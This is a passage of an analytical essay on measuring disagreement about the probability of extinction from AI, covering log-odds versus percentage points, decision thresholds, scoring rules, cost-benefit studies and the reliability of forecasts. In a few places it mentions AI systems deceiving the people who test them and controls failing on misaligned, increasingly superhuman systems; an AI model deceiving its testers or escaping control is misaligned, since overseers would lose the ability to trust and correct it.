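The obvious objection to measuring disagreement in percentage points is that it makes important changes look small. In the earlier example, Ada moves from 0.1% to 1% while Ben stays at 25%. She now expects 80 million deaths instead of 8 million. If a $10 billion program would remove a tenth of the risk, she used to think it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Now she thinks it would save 8 million, at $1,250 each. The case for spending on prevention has become ten times as strong, but the gap between her and Ben has only fallen from 24.9 percentage points to 24.

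Defenders can reply that this confuses how much Ada has changed with how far she still is from Ben. Ben expects 2 billion deaths, and thinks the same program would save 200 million lives at $50 each. Ada's change of mind narrowed the gap between them from 1.99 billion expected deaths to 1.92 billion. Ben would be right to feel she had conceded very little of what he believes. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it means that a referee who reports only the gap will leave out most of Ada's change of mind.

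The gap also shrinks whenever both people become less worried, the same weakness seen with shared evidence. Defenders answer that less then depends on who is right. If Ada and Ben both divide their original estimates by ten, the difference in expected deaths drops from about 2 billion to about 200 million. The defenders are right about this, and it is a good reason to worry less about the disagreement, but it doesn't show that a debate has resolved it.

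A single high estimate can distort an average of probabilities, just as a single very low one can distort an average of log-odds. If ten skeptics all say 0.1% and one switches to 50%, the group's average probability rises to 5.1%, although the other nine haven't changed their estimates. But one person in a group of ten can never shift the average probability by more than ten percentage points, while there is no limit to how far one person can shift the average log-odds.

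### When the ratio matters more than the difference

The difference between two probabilities isn't always what matters in expected-value reasoning. Suppose Ada and Ben can spend $10 billion on either the AI program or a pandemic program that they both expect to save 2 million lives. When Ada puts the risk at 0.1%, she expects the AI program to save 800,000 lives, so she prefers the pandemic program. When she raises her estimate to 1%, she expects it to save 8 million, so she prefers the AI program, as Ben already did. They now agree on which program to fund, though the gap between their probabilities has hardly changed.

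More generally, if a program costs $c$ and removes a fraction $f$ of a risk, its expected benefit per dollar is

$$\frac{f\,p\,L}{c}$$

To rank causes, one divides this figure for one cause by the figure for another. Multiplying $p$ by ten makes work on AI ten times as cost-effective relative to everything else, whether $p$ began at 0.1% or at 5%. Tetlock and colleagues have this kind of choice in mind when they write that society can't prepare for every threat and "must set priorities". They ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That rise of only nine percentage points could move pandemics from the middle of a list of dangers to the top.

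The difference is the right quantity when the question is how much a policy is worth in total. If a law would remove a fraction $f$ of the risk at a cost $C$, measured in the same units as the harm $L$, Ada values it at $f p_A L-C$ and Ben at $f p_B L-C$, so their valuations differ by $f(p_B-p_A)L$. They might still both vote for the law, since even a large difference can leave both of them above the threshold for action. If a policy would instead cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, as in Gowers's calculation, they expect the same benefit from it, and neither the ratio nor the difference between their estimates matters.

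Ranking causes depends on the ratio of probabilities, which log-odds do not measure when risks are large. The engineer at 50% expects five times as many deaths as the engineer at 10%, but their odds differ by a factor of nine. Between 90% and 99%, expected deaths rise by a tenth while the odds rise elevenfold. Someone who wants to rank causes should therefore compare log probabilities rather than log-odds.

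Ranking also raises the problem of very small numbers again. AI's place above or below asteroids could depend on whether its risk is one in a million or one in 100,000, and nobody has shown that they can distinguish the two. Ada's move from 0.1% to 1% is easier to take seriously, though even that distinction is finer than any Friedman and colleagues could confirm.

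## The case for judging agreement by what people would do

When Ada raised her estimate from 0.1% to 1%, she and Ben came to agree about which program to fund, although the gap between their probabilities hardly changed. Some people would say that this is the kind of agreement that matters, and that a difference between two estimates is important only if it would lead people to choose differently. They would compare Ada and Ben by asking which precautions each would support.

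### The threshold for a precaution

Suppose that a catastrophe would do an amount of harm $L$, and that a precaution costs $C$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at $p$ expects the precaution to prevent $r\,p\,L$ of harm. It is worth its cost if this is greater than $C$, which means

$$p>\frac{C}{rL}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth buying.

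Suppose, for example, that 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, roughly the figure US agencies use when they decide how much to spend on saving an American life. The total loss is then $80 quadrillion. Suppose also that each precaution removes 1% of the risk, which Ada puts at 0.12% and Ben at 20%.

| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Ada (0.12%) | Ben (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.0125% | Supports | Supports |
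| $1 trillion | 0.125% | Narrowly opposes | Supports |
| $20 trillion | 2.5% | Opposes | Supports |
| $200 trillion | 25% | Opposes | Opposes |

Ada thinks removing 1% of the risk is worth $960 billion, and Ben thinks it is worth $160 trillion. They agree about any precaution that costs less than the lower figure or more than the higher one, and disagree about everything in between.

The answers depend on the other assumptions as well as the probabilities. If a life is worth $1 million, every threshold is ten times as high, and Ada narrowly opposes even the $100 billion program. If she counts a thousand future people for each person alive today, every threshold is about a thousand times lower, and she supports the $20 trillion measure without changing her estimate of the risk.

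Comparing people this way can also reverse an earlier conclusion. Two engineers at 10% and 50% seemed much further apart than two economists at 0.0001% and 0.01%, because the engineers differed by billions of expected deaths. With the values used here, the engineers disagree only about precautions that cost between $80 trillion and $400 trillion, which nobody is likely to propose. The economists disagree about precautions that cost between $800 million and $80 billion, a range that includes many real government programs.

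### Why the two scales give different answers

Imagine a long list of possible precautions. Ada and Ben disagree about the ones whose thresholds lie between their two estimates, so the extent of their disagreement depends on how many thresholds lie there. If the thresholds are evenly spaced in probability, the number is proportional to the gap in percentage points. If they are evenly spaced in log-odds, with about as many between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 9%, the number is proportional to the gap in log-odds. In symbols, with $t$ for the threshold,

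$$\int_{p_A}^{p_B}dt=p_B-p_A\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_{p_A}^{p_B}\frac{dt}{t(1-t)}=\log\text{odds}_{\text{Ben}}-\log\text{odds}_{\text{Ada}}$$

So each scale measures how many decisions two people would make differently, and the scales differ in which decisions people are assumed to face.

In the earlier example, Ada's move from 0.1% to 1% looked large in log-odds, and Ben's move from 25% to 15% looked large in percentage points. With the values in the table, Ada's move settles their disagreement about precautions that cost between $800 billion and $8 trillion. Ben's move settles it for precautions that cost between $120 trillion and $200 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. If every available precaution removes about 1% of the risk, Ada's move is much more useful. Ben's move would matter more if the available precautions cost a lot and did very little. For example,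 a precaution that cost $1.5 trillion and removed only 0.01% of the risk would have a threshold of about 19%.

### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

The same two weightings correspond to the two best-known scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a probability forecast $p$ once the outcome is known. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error, $(p-y)^2$. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both.

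| Estimate | Brier, catastrophe | Brier, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.999998 | Almost 0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| Ada, 0.12% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.7 | 0.001 |
| Ben, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.22 |

If the catastrophe happens, Ada's Brier score is hardly better than that of someone who said one in a million, but her logarithmic score is about half as bad as theirs.

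Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they believe. Some natural-looking formulas lack this property. If Ben's penalty were the distance between his forecast and the outcome, he would expect a penalty of 0.32 for honestly saying 20% and only 0.20 for saying 0%.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that there is no obvious reason to prefer any one of them. The statistician Mark Schervish had already provided a way to choose in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). He showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted total of the losses from mistaken decisions across all possible thresholds, and that the rules differ only in the weights.

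Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and would prevent a loss of 1, so its threshold is $c$. Someone who buys it when no catastrophe is coming wastes $c$. Someone who fails to buy it when a catastrophe is coming loses 1 instead of $c$, which is $1-c$ more than necessary. The other two combinations involve no mistake.

Now suppose the catastrophe happens. A forecaster at $p$ has declined every precaution with a threshold above $p$, and each of those choices was a mistake. Adding up the losses with a constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and adding them up with a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$ gives the logarithmic score:

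$$\int_p^1 2(1-c)\,dc=(1-p)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_p^1\frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\ln p$$

If there is no catastrophe, the mistakes are the precautions with thresholds below $p$, and the same method gives a Brier score of $p^2$ and a logarithmic score of $-\ln(1-p)$. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the Brier case and leaves the logarithmic one as an exercise.

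The Brier score therefore weights thresholds evenly in probability, and the logarithmic score weights them evenly in log-odds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the logarithmic score's weight grows without limit near 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.1% gets about 250 times the weight of a threshold of 50%.

The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein (2017) argues in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right scoring rule for a person depends on which decisions that person expects to face and how much is at stake in each. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella or have a picnic, it matters whether the chance of rain is above or below about 50%, but the difference between 1% and 5% hardly matters. For someone insuring a house against fire, 1% and 0.01% are very different, so something like the logarithmic rule is appropriate. But even the homeowner has no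 use for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, because no insurance decision depends on it.

For AI risk too, the logarithmic scale seems reasonable over the range of probabilities where governments and companies have real choices to make, and seems to exaggerate differences below that range. This is a reason to truncate tiny estimates whether or not people meant them. The floor can be the probability at which the cheapest precaution worth discussing becomes worthwhile.

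Medical statisticians have had a similar argument. Critics of the Brier score objected that it gives weight to thresholds no doctor would use. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) respond by deriving versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for a decision about a biopsy.

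Suppose the AI precautions under discussion have thresholds from 0.01% to 5%, evenly spaced in log-odds. With the values in the first table, these precautions would cost between $80 billion and $40 trillion. Ada at 0.12% and Ben at 20% disagree about 60% of the precautions. If Ada goes up to 1.2%, they disagree about 23%. If Ben comes down to 10% instead, they still disagree about 60%, because 20% and 10% are both above every threshold.

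### What cost-benefit studies assume and find

These thresholds came from invented precautions. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out what spending on real ones would be worth.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per head. That figure excludes the value of future generations.

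Jones then builds a model in which a single risk of extinction arrives after ten years. With no spending, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that part. Jones finds that people who care only about their own lives should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, they should spend 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the initial risk from between 0% and 2% and varied the other assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

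The zeros appear because the model has a threshold. If the first dollar of spending doesn't pay for itself, no later dollar will either. With Jones's baseline values, the threshold is about 0.24%, so Ada would spend nothing and Ben would spend a great deal.

However, the 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending that much for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income and lowers their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values a life at about 120 years of income after discounting, so this reduction is worth only 0.4 years of income. In the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count all ten years of spending when calculating how much risk it removes, but only one year when calculating the cost. Counting the full cost raises the threshold to about 2.4%, and the best amount to spend against a 1% risk becomes zero. The calculation of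 $100,000 per person still holds, but it gives the value of removing the whole risk and doesn't show whether anyone can remove it at that price.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

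Several of their choices deliberately understate the package's benefit. They ignore everyone outside the United States, use a low value of $7 million a life, and discount by 7% a year as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade. The benefit is still $646 billion. Their best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 points, which would make the benefit over five times the cost.

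The argument depends mostly on the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support this estimate with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is plausible if, as they estimate, the total risk for the decade is about 1.85%. But on their conservative valuation, the package has to cut the risk by 0.062 percentage points to break even. Anyone who puts the decade's risk from all three causes below 0.062% would have to reject the package, even if it worked perfectly.

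The AI part is much cheaper. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. If Ada spreads her 0.12% evenly over the years to 2100, she has about 0.016% for the decade, so the spending must remove a tenth of that risk to be worthwhile to her. For Ben, it needs to remove only about 1/2,000 of the risk. Ada therefore has a reason to support the program, but only if she thinks the money will be very well spent.

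### Agreement on cheap precautions

Some people with low estimates say they want the same policies as people with high ones. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on a 2023 project that brought skeptics together with people concerned about AI. One skeptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high".

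The second remark is true only of cheap policies. If the catastrophe would kill 60% of humanity, removing 1% of the risk is worth up to $4.8 trillion to someone who puts the risk at 1% and up to $120 trillion to someone who puts it at 25%. Both would support a program that did this for $100 billion, but only the second would support one that cost $20 trillion. The quotation doesn't make clear whether the skeptic had only cheap policies in mind or meant that both estimates justify almost any cost.

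People agree even more easily on a goal when no sacrifice is specified. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone at 0.12% and someone at 20% could both sign it without indicating how much they would give up to reduce that risk.

A more informative case is a joint statement by people with opposite expectations about AI. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become far more capable than people. That month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November, members of both groups published their points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal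 Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

They agree that nobody has solved AI alignment, and that society should invest both in alignment research and in developing controls that would work on a misaligned system. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They think that governments need more technical expertise and that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also want governments to watch for companies making rapid AI progress in secret.

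These are substantial commitments, and a legislator could act on them without deciding which group is right about the future. But the statement includes nothing as drastic as a long pause in AI development. It therefore supports the view that people with very different forecasts can agree about precautions with low thresholds, but it doesn't show whether they would agree about those with higher thresholds.

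Their reasons differ too. Kapoor and Narayanan think that controls other than alignment will help manage the effects of AI. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems, but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's separate reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the claims that control without alignment is enough and that society can set "speculative" risks aside. If controls work well on every system that companies release over the next few years, Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably conclude that alignment research deserves less money, while AI Futures Project could conclude that it is more urgent than ever. They would then no longer agree about what to fund, even though neither group had changed its view of how AI works.

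People can also support the same policy because of different dangers. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the pandemic measures in their package are worthwhile just for reducing the chance of another pandemic like Covid-19. Someone who thought there was no chance of human extinction could support those measures, so we can't infer from a person's support whether they agree with anyone else about extinction.

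A pause is a harder test because people may disagree about its effects as well as the size of the risk. Suppose a pause would cost the world $20 trillion in delayed benefits. If it removed 5% of the risk, its threshold would be 0.5%, so Ben would support it and Ada would oppose it. If it removed 25%, the threshold would be 0.1%, and both would support it. If Ben thought a pause would only put less careful developers in the lead, he would oppose it however little it cost, and could vote the same way as a skeptic who thought there was no danger.

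There is some evidence that the two sides in the 2023 project differed in this way. All the concerned participants said they would lower their estimates if governments adopted a set of AI policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues found the skeptics more divided about what events like this would show, and more likely to say their estimates wouldn't change. The answers are only indirect evidence of how well people think a policy would work, because adopting it would also show that governments were taking the danger seriously.

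Yes-or-no choices also give a coarse measure of disagreement. If Ada goes from 0.12% to 0.13%, she crosses the threshold for the $1 trillion precaution and joins Ben in supporting it, although she has barely changed her mind. If Ben falls from 20% to 3%, he still supports the $20 trillion measure, so a referee who looked only at that choice would miss a very large change. Asking each of them for the highest price they would pay avoids both problems. But if the harm and the effect of the precaution are fixed, that price is their probability multiplied by a constant, so the referee again has to decide whether to compare the prices by subtraction or division.

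A referee who does use choices should at least fix the list of precautions, with a price and an expected effect for each, before the debate starts, because the list affects whether the debaters appear to agree. Ada and Ben might already agree on audits and reporting rules before the debate, but if every measure on the list cost $20 trillion, Ada could raise her estimate tenfold without either of them changing a vote.

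## The case that the numbers are too unreliable for either scale

Measuring the gap between Ada and Ben only makes sense if 0.12% and 20% are stable descriptions of what they believe. The same is true of comparing the precautions they would support, because their support depends on those numbers. Some critics think nobody can estimate the risk from AI to within a factor of ten. If so, a referee who sees Ada go from 0.1% to 1% can't tell whether she has changed her mind or her answers just vary from day to day.

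### How much the format matters

The college graduates' median for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, and their median for human extinction from any cause also fell. When the organizers of the 2022 tournament asked the 912 graduates for a percentage, their median chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. The follow-up asked for a "1 in X" answer and gave ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median was then 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Some retellings mistakenly compare the 5% for any cause with the 1 in 30 million for AI.

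The ratio between the two risks hardly changed with the format. The median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for extinction from AI in percentages, and twice as high in the "1 in X" format. The graduates seem to have had a rough idea of how the two risks compare, but very little idea of how large either one is.

The follow-up changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. A better test would also pair percentages with rare events, and "1 in X" with common ones such as rolling a five.

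The organizers tried the second format only on the graduates. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with odds. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

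### The spread within each group

The tournament's participants disagreed more within their groups than the groups disagreed with each other. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. At least a tenth of them put the risk below 1 in 5 million, and some answered zero. The 29 AI experts' estimates for 2100 were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but their estimates for 2030 varied by a factor of about 10 billion. By comparison, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 8 for 2100 and about 200 for 2030.

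One eccentric answer can add several orders of magnitude to a range, so the middle half of a group's answers is a fairer measure of its spread. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. That is a factor of 54 in odds, or nearly 12 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the two groups' medians on either scale. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from almost zero to 1%. That spread is smaller than the 2.6-point gap between the medians in percentage points, but larger than the gap in log-odds, because the superforecasters' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

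Answers of 0% are also a problem on the log-odds scale, because they have no finite log-odds and an analyst has to replace them with a small number or leave them out. Suppose nine people say 0.1% and a tenth says 0%. If the analyst records the zero as one in a quadrillion, the standard deviation of the group's answers is 3.6 orders of magnitude. If the analyst records it as one in a million, the standard deviation is 0.9, and if the analyst leaves it out, the standard deviation is zero. Quartiles and medians avoid this problem.

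A group's median can be stable even when its members' forecasts vary widely. For the superforecasters' median on extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% confidence interval was only about twice the bottom, so another sample of superforecasters would probably have given a similar figure. But a stable median can still be inaccurate, and critics mostly doubt its accuracy.

### Whether any method supports the estimates

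Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these estimates in public policy, but not to forecasting as research or as a guide to private decisions. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence. They think a government must justify restricting people's freedom to the people affected, and that a forecaster's number doesn't do this.

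Insurers can justify their estimates with past cases. The estimated risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which drivers an insurer uses for comparison, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

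A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and destroy harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power human-level AI would need, based on guesses about the brain. Those guesses are much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and they don't address loss of control.

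That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". The tournament's participants wrote long explanations of their forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor found few quantitative models in them. They thought the forecasters were mostly speculating, as anyone else would, about what a superintelligent AI might do.

A reader of their essay also argued that AI risk lacks a clear baseline. The risk from asteroids is well defined if we suppose that nobody tries to deflect one, but companies already try to make AI systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is could still give very different estimates because they expect different amounts of safety work.

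Forecasters of elections and wars also rely on judgment, and we trust the good ones because of their records. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that records can't help with AI risk. Suppose two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are evenly distributed between 0% and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same unless the true probability is below 1%, in which case it answers 1%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster will score better, we would need about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

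But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck in which events happen hides the difference in skill. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, and these two would differ only on those with a true probability below 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is the lower limit on the second forecaster's answers, the first gains an average of about $\varepsilon^2/4$ per question on the logarithmic score, and the variance of the difference is also about $\varepsilon^2/4$. The number of questions needed is then

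$$N\approx1.645^2\times\frac{\varepsilon^2/4}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2}\approx\frac{10.8}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, that is about 108,000 questions, and the Brier score needs about 81,000. Nobody answers that many, but a referee could instead ask only about rare events. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, we can be fairly confident that this person overestimates rare events, because that result would have only a 5% chance if the forecasts were right.

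So we can identify people who greatly overestimate rare events in general, but it is harder to know whether someone who judges coups and earthquakes well will also judge AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point too, with the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens are about to land. I think this is their best argument against relying on track records, and it doesn't depend on how many questions a test would need.

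### Dependence on the language of description

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues, more radically, that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't settle on one number. The essay calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same value once the evidence is in. It argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, unlike the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact, where observations of orbits push all the frameworks toward the same answer.

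The reasoner in the argument starts by giving simpler theories more weight. A theory's simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves the weight. But that length depends on the programming language. The essay's example is a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied with a parable about an approaching asteroid. Describing catastrophe might take a short program in a language built around one of these pictures and a long program in a language built around the other.

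Suppose one group of theories puts the risk at 50% and another puts it at 0.1%. In the first language, the high-risk theories are ten bits shorter, so they start with 1,024 times the weight of the low-risk theories. In the second language, the low-risk theories have that advantage. If $w$ is the weight on the high-risk theories, the overall estimate is

$$P=w\times0.5+(1-w)\times0.001$$

This gives about 50% in the first language and 0.15% in the second, so a ten-bit difference in description length is enough to produce nearly all of the disagreement.

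The essay argues that evidence can't correct the starting weights here as it normally would, because another year without a catastrophe fits both groups of theories equally well. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the weights barely change. Not every number is equally good, since one language can be translated into the other and the length of the translation limits how far the weights can differ. But no observation short of the catastrophe would help us decide between 50% and 0.15%.

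A commenter objected that people on a planet never hit by a meteor could still know they were in trouble if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. Ordinary knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics might inform judgments about AI in the same way. The essay's author replied that the people on that planet agree about gravity, whereas people who disagree about AI dispute the mechanism itself.

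The reply explains why agreement is hard, but it doesn't show that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Theories that predict different futures often predict different things along the way, such as how often AI systems deceive the people testing them. The essay gives an example of evidence that isn't neutral, in which an AI system finds many unknown security flaws. People using one framework take this as a sign that capabilities are outrunning control and raise their estimate, while people using the other take it as a warning that will lead governments to regulate and lower theirs. That could widen the gap, but it also means the estimates respond to evidence. The author proposes that the two sides agree in advance on which way a particular event should move their estimates.

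If an existential catastrophe is a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, no finite record can confirm one, because humanity might always recover later. The essay shows that any test that must give a verdict after a finite time will misclassify some futures. This is a good reason to ask about extinction by 2100, which people could at least in principle determine by that date.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

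Suppose someone thinks the risk could be anything from one in a million to 10%, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The median of their estimate is about 0.03%, and the mean is about 0.9%. Two people with this same view could give answers that differ by a factor of 27 if one reported the median and the other the mean. That is a bigger ratio than the one between the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the usual scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean, while the median may be closer to what we would call their true belief.

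Even this person has a definite distribution, and so a definite mean. Someone who uses imprecise probability declines to choose one and gives a range instead, such as 0.02% to 2%. The person's evidence doesn't favor any probability in that range over the others. The ends of the range can be read as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and assume someone survives to pay it. This person would buy the ticket for up to 2 cents and sell it for $2 or more. At prices in between, the person isn't committed to buying or selling.

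Suppose Ada's range is 0.02% to 2%, and Ben's is 1% to 40%. The ranges overlap between 1% and 2%, so neither of them rules out the probabilities in that interval. Overlap improves on the earlier measures because it doesn't depend on whether we plot the ranges in percentage points or log-odds. Shared evidence can't create or remove it either. If both accept evidence that favors danger by 10 to 1, Ada's range becomes about 0.2% to 17% and Ben's becomes about 9% to 87%, so the ranges still overlap.

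But overlap is too easy to get. If Ada widens her range to 0–100%, it overlaps with everybody's, even though she has learned nothing. She also can't learn anything afterward, because no finite amount of evidence will narrow a range that includes every probability. A stricter standard would require Ada and Ben to have the same range. To measure how far they are from that, we would need the distances between their lower ends and between their upper ends, which would again require choosing a scale.

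Critics also object that imprecise probability can justify turning down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet wins $12 if an event happens and loses $8 if it doesn't, and another wins $12 if the event doesn't happen and loses $8 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $4. The first bet is favorable if the probability is above 40%, and the second if it is below 60%. Someone with a range of 30% to 70% could decline each bet because it might be unfavorable. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

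Lohn proposes a different way to report ignorance, based on a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You have 1/6 certainty of rolling a star, 2/6 certainty of not rolling one, and 3/6 ignorance. Lohn calls the certainty of a star your Belief in it. Its Plausibility is 1 minus the certainty of no star, or 4/6. If you ignored the three unseen sides, you would estimate the probability of a star as 1/3.

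Applied to AI, the three numbers are certainty of catastrophe $C$, certainty of no catastrophe $N$, and ignorance $I$, which add up to 1. Lohn takes the probability to be $C/(C+N)$, so the odds are simply $C/N$. The log-odds gap between two people therefore splits into a disagreement about the evidence for catastrophe and a disagreement about the evidence against it:

$$\log\text{odds}_{\text{Ben}}-\log\text{odds}_{\text{Ada}}=\log\frac{C_B}{C_A}+\log\frac{N_A}{N_B}$$

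Lohn shows that the skeptics' 0.1% and the concerned participants' 25% in the 2023 project could both come from a Belief in catastrophe of 0.05%. The skeptics would have 49.95% certainty that it won't happen, and the concerned participants 0.15%. The whole disagreement would then be about the evidence *against* catastrophe, and more discussion of how AI might kill everyone would waste time. Lohn acknowledges that this is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these numbers. Based on their arguments, Lohn expects that the two groups really did differ in Belief.

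Lohn's formula is harder to defend when ignorance dominates. For the concerned group in this example, it gives 25% because it uses only the 0.2% of the total that isn't ignorance. Someone who divided the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get 49.95%. With complete ignorance, the formula gives no answer because it divides zero by zero.

Combining people's answers requires further choices. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and compares two rules for combining their judgments. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part of their evidence and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance.

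| What the experts' other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that people asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable. Even if nobody should trust the figures, separate answers about the evidence on each side could show Ada and Ben what to argue about.

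### Whether we can do without numbers

Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, defends the numbers as a starting point for discussion. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that experts and accurate forecasters might both be wrong, but that policy debates are harder without a set of probabilities to disagree with. Karger compares the numbers to regular surveys that ask professional forecasters about inflation. The comparison is only partly convincing, because inflation forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

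Still, numbers can expose disagreements that words hide. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways. It shows at least as clearly that people use the same word differently, which nobody would have noticed if Khan hadn't given a number. Narayanan and Kapoor add that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist, which would put their own limit near 0.015%. So even they find a rough order of magnitude useful for explaining what they mean.

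Rounding made the superforecasters' forecasts less accurate. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that replacing numbers with verbal phrases makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate too, though she said false precision can be a real concern. Nobody has shown this for forecasts of AI extinction, but anyone who wants to replace p(doom) with "unlikely" should expect to lose some accuracy.

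Governments still have to decide what to do, which is a harder problem. Each of the earlier precautions removes 1% of the risk. Ada's range of 0.02% to 2% is above the threshold for the $100 billion program and below the threshold for the $20 trillion one, so those decisions are easy. But the threshold for the $1 trillion program is 0.125%, which is inside her range. She supports that program if she acts whenever the top of her range would justify it, and opposes it if she acts only when the bottom would. She can't tell from her evidence which rule to use.

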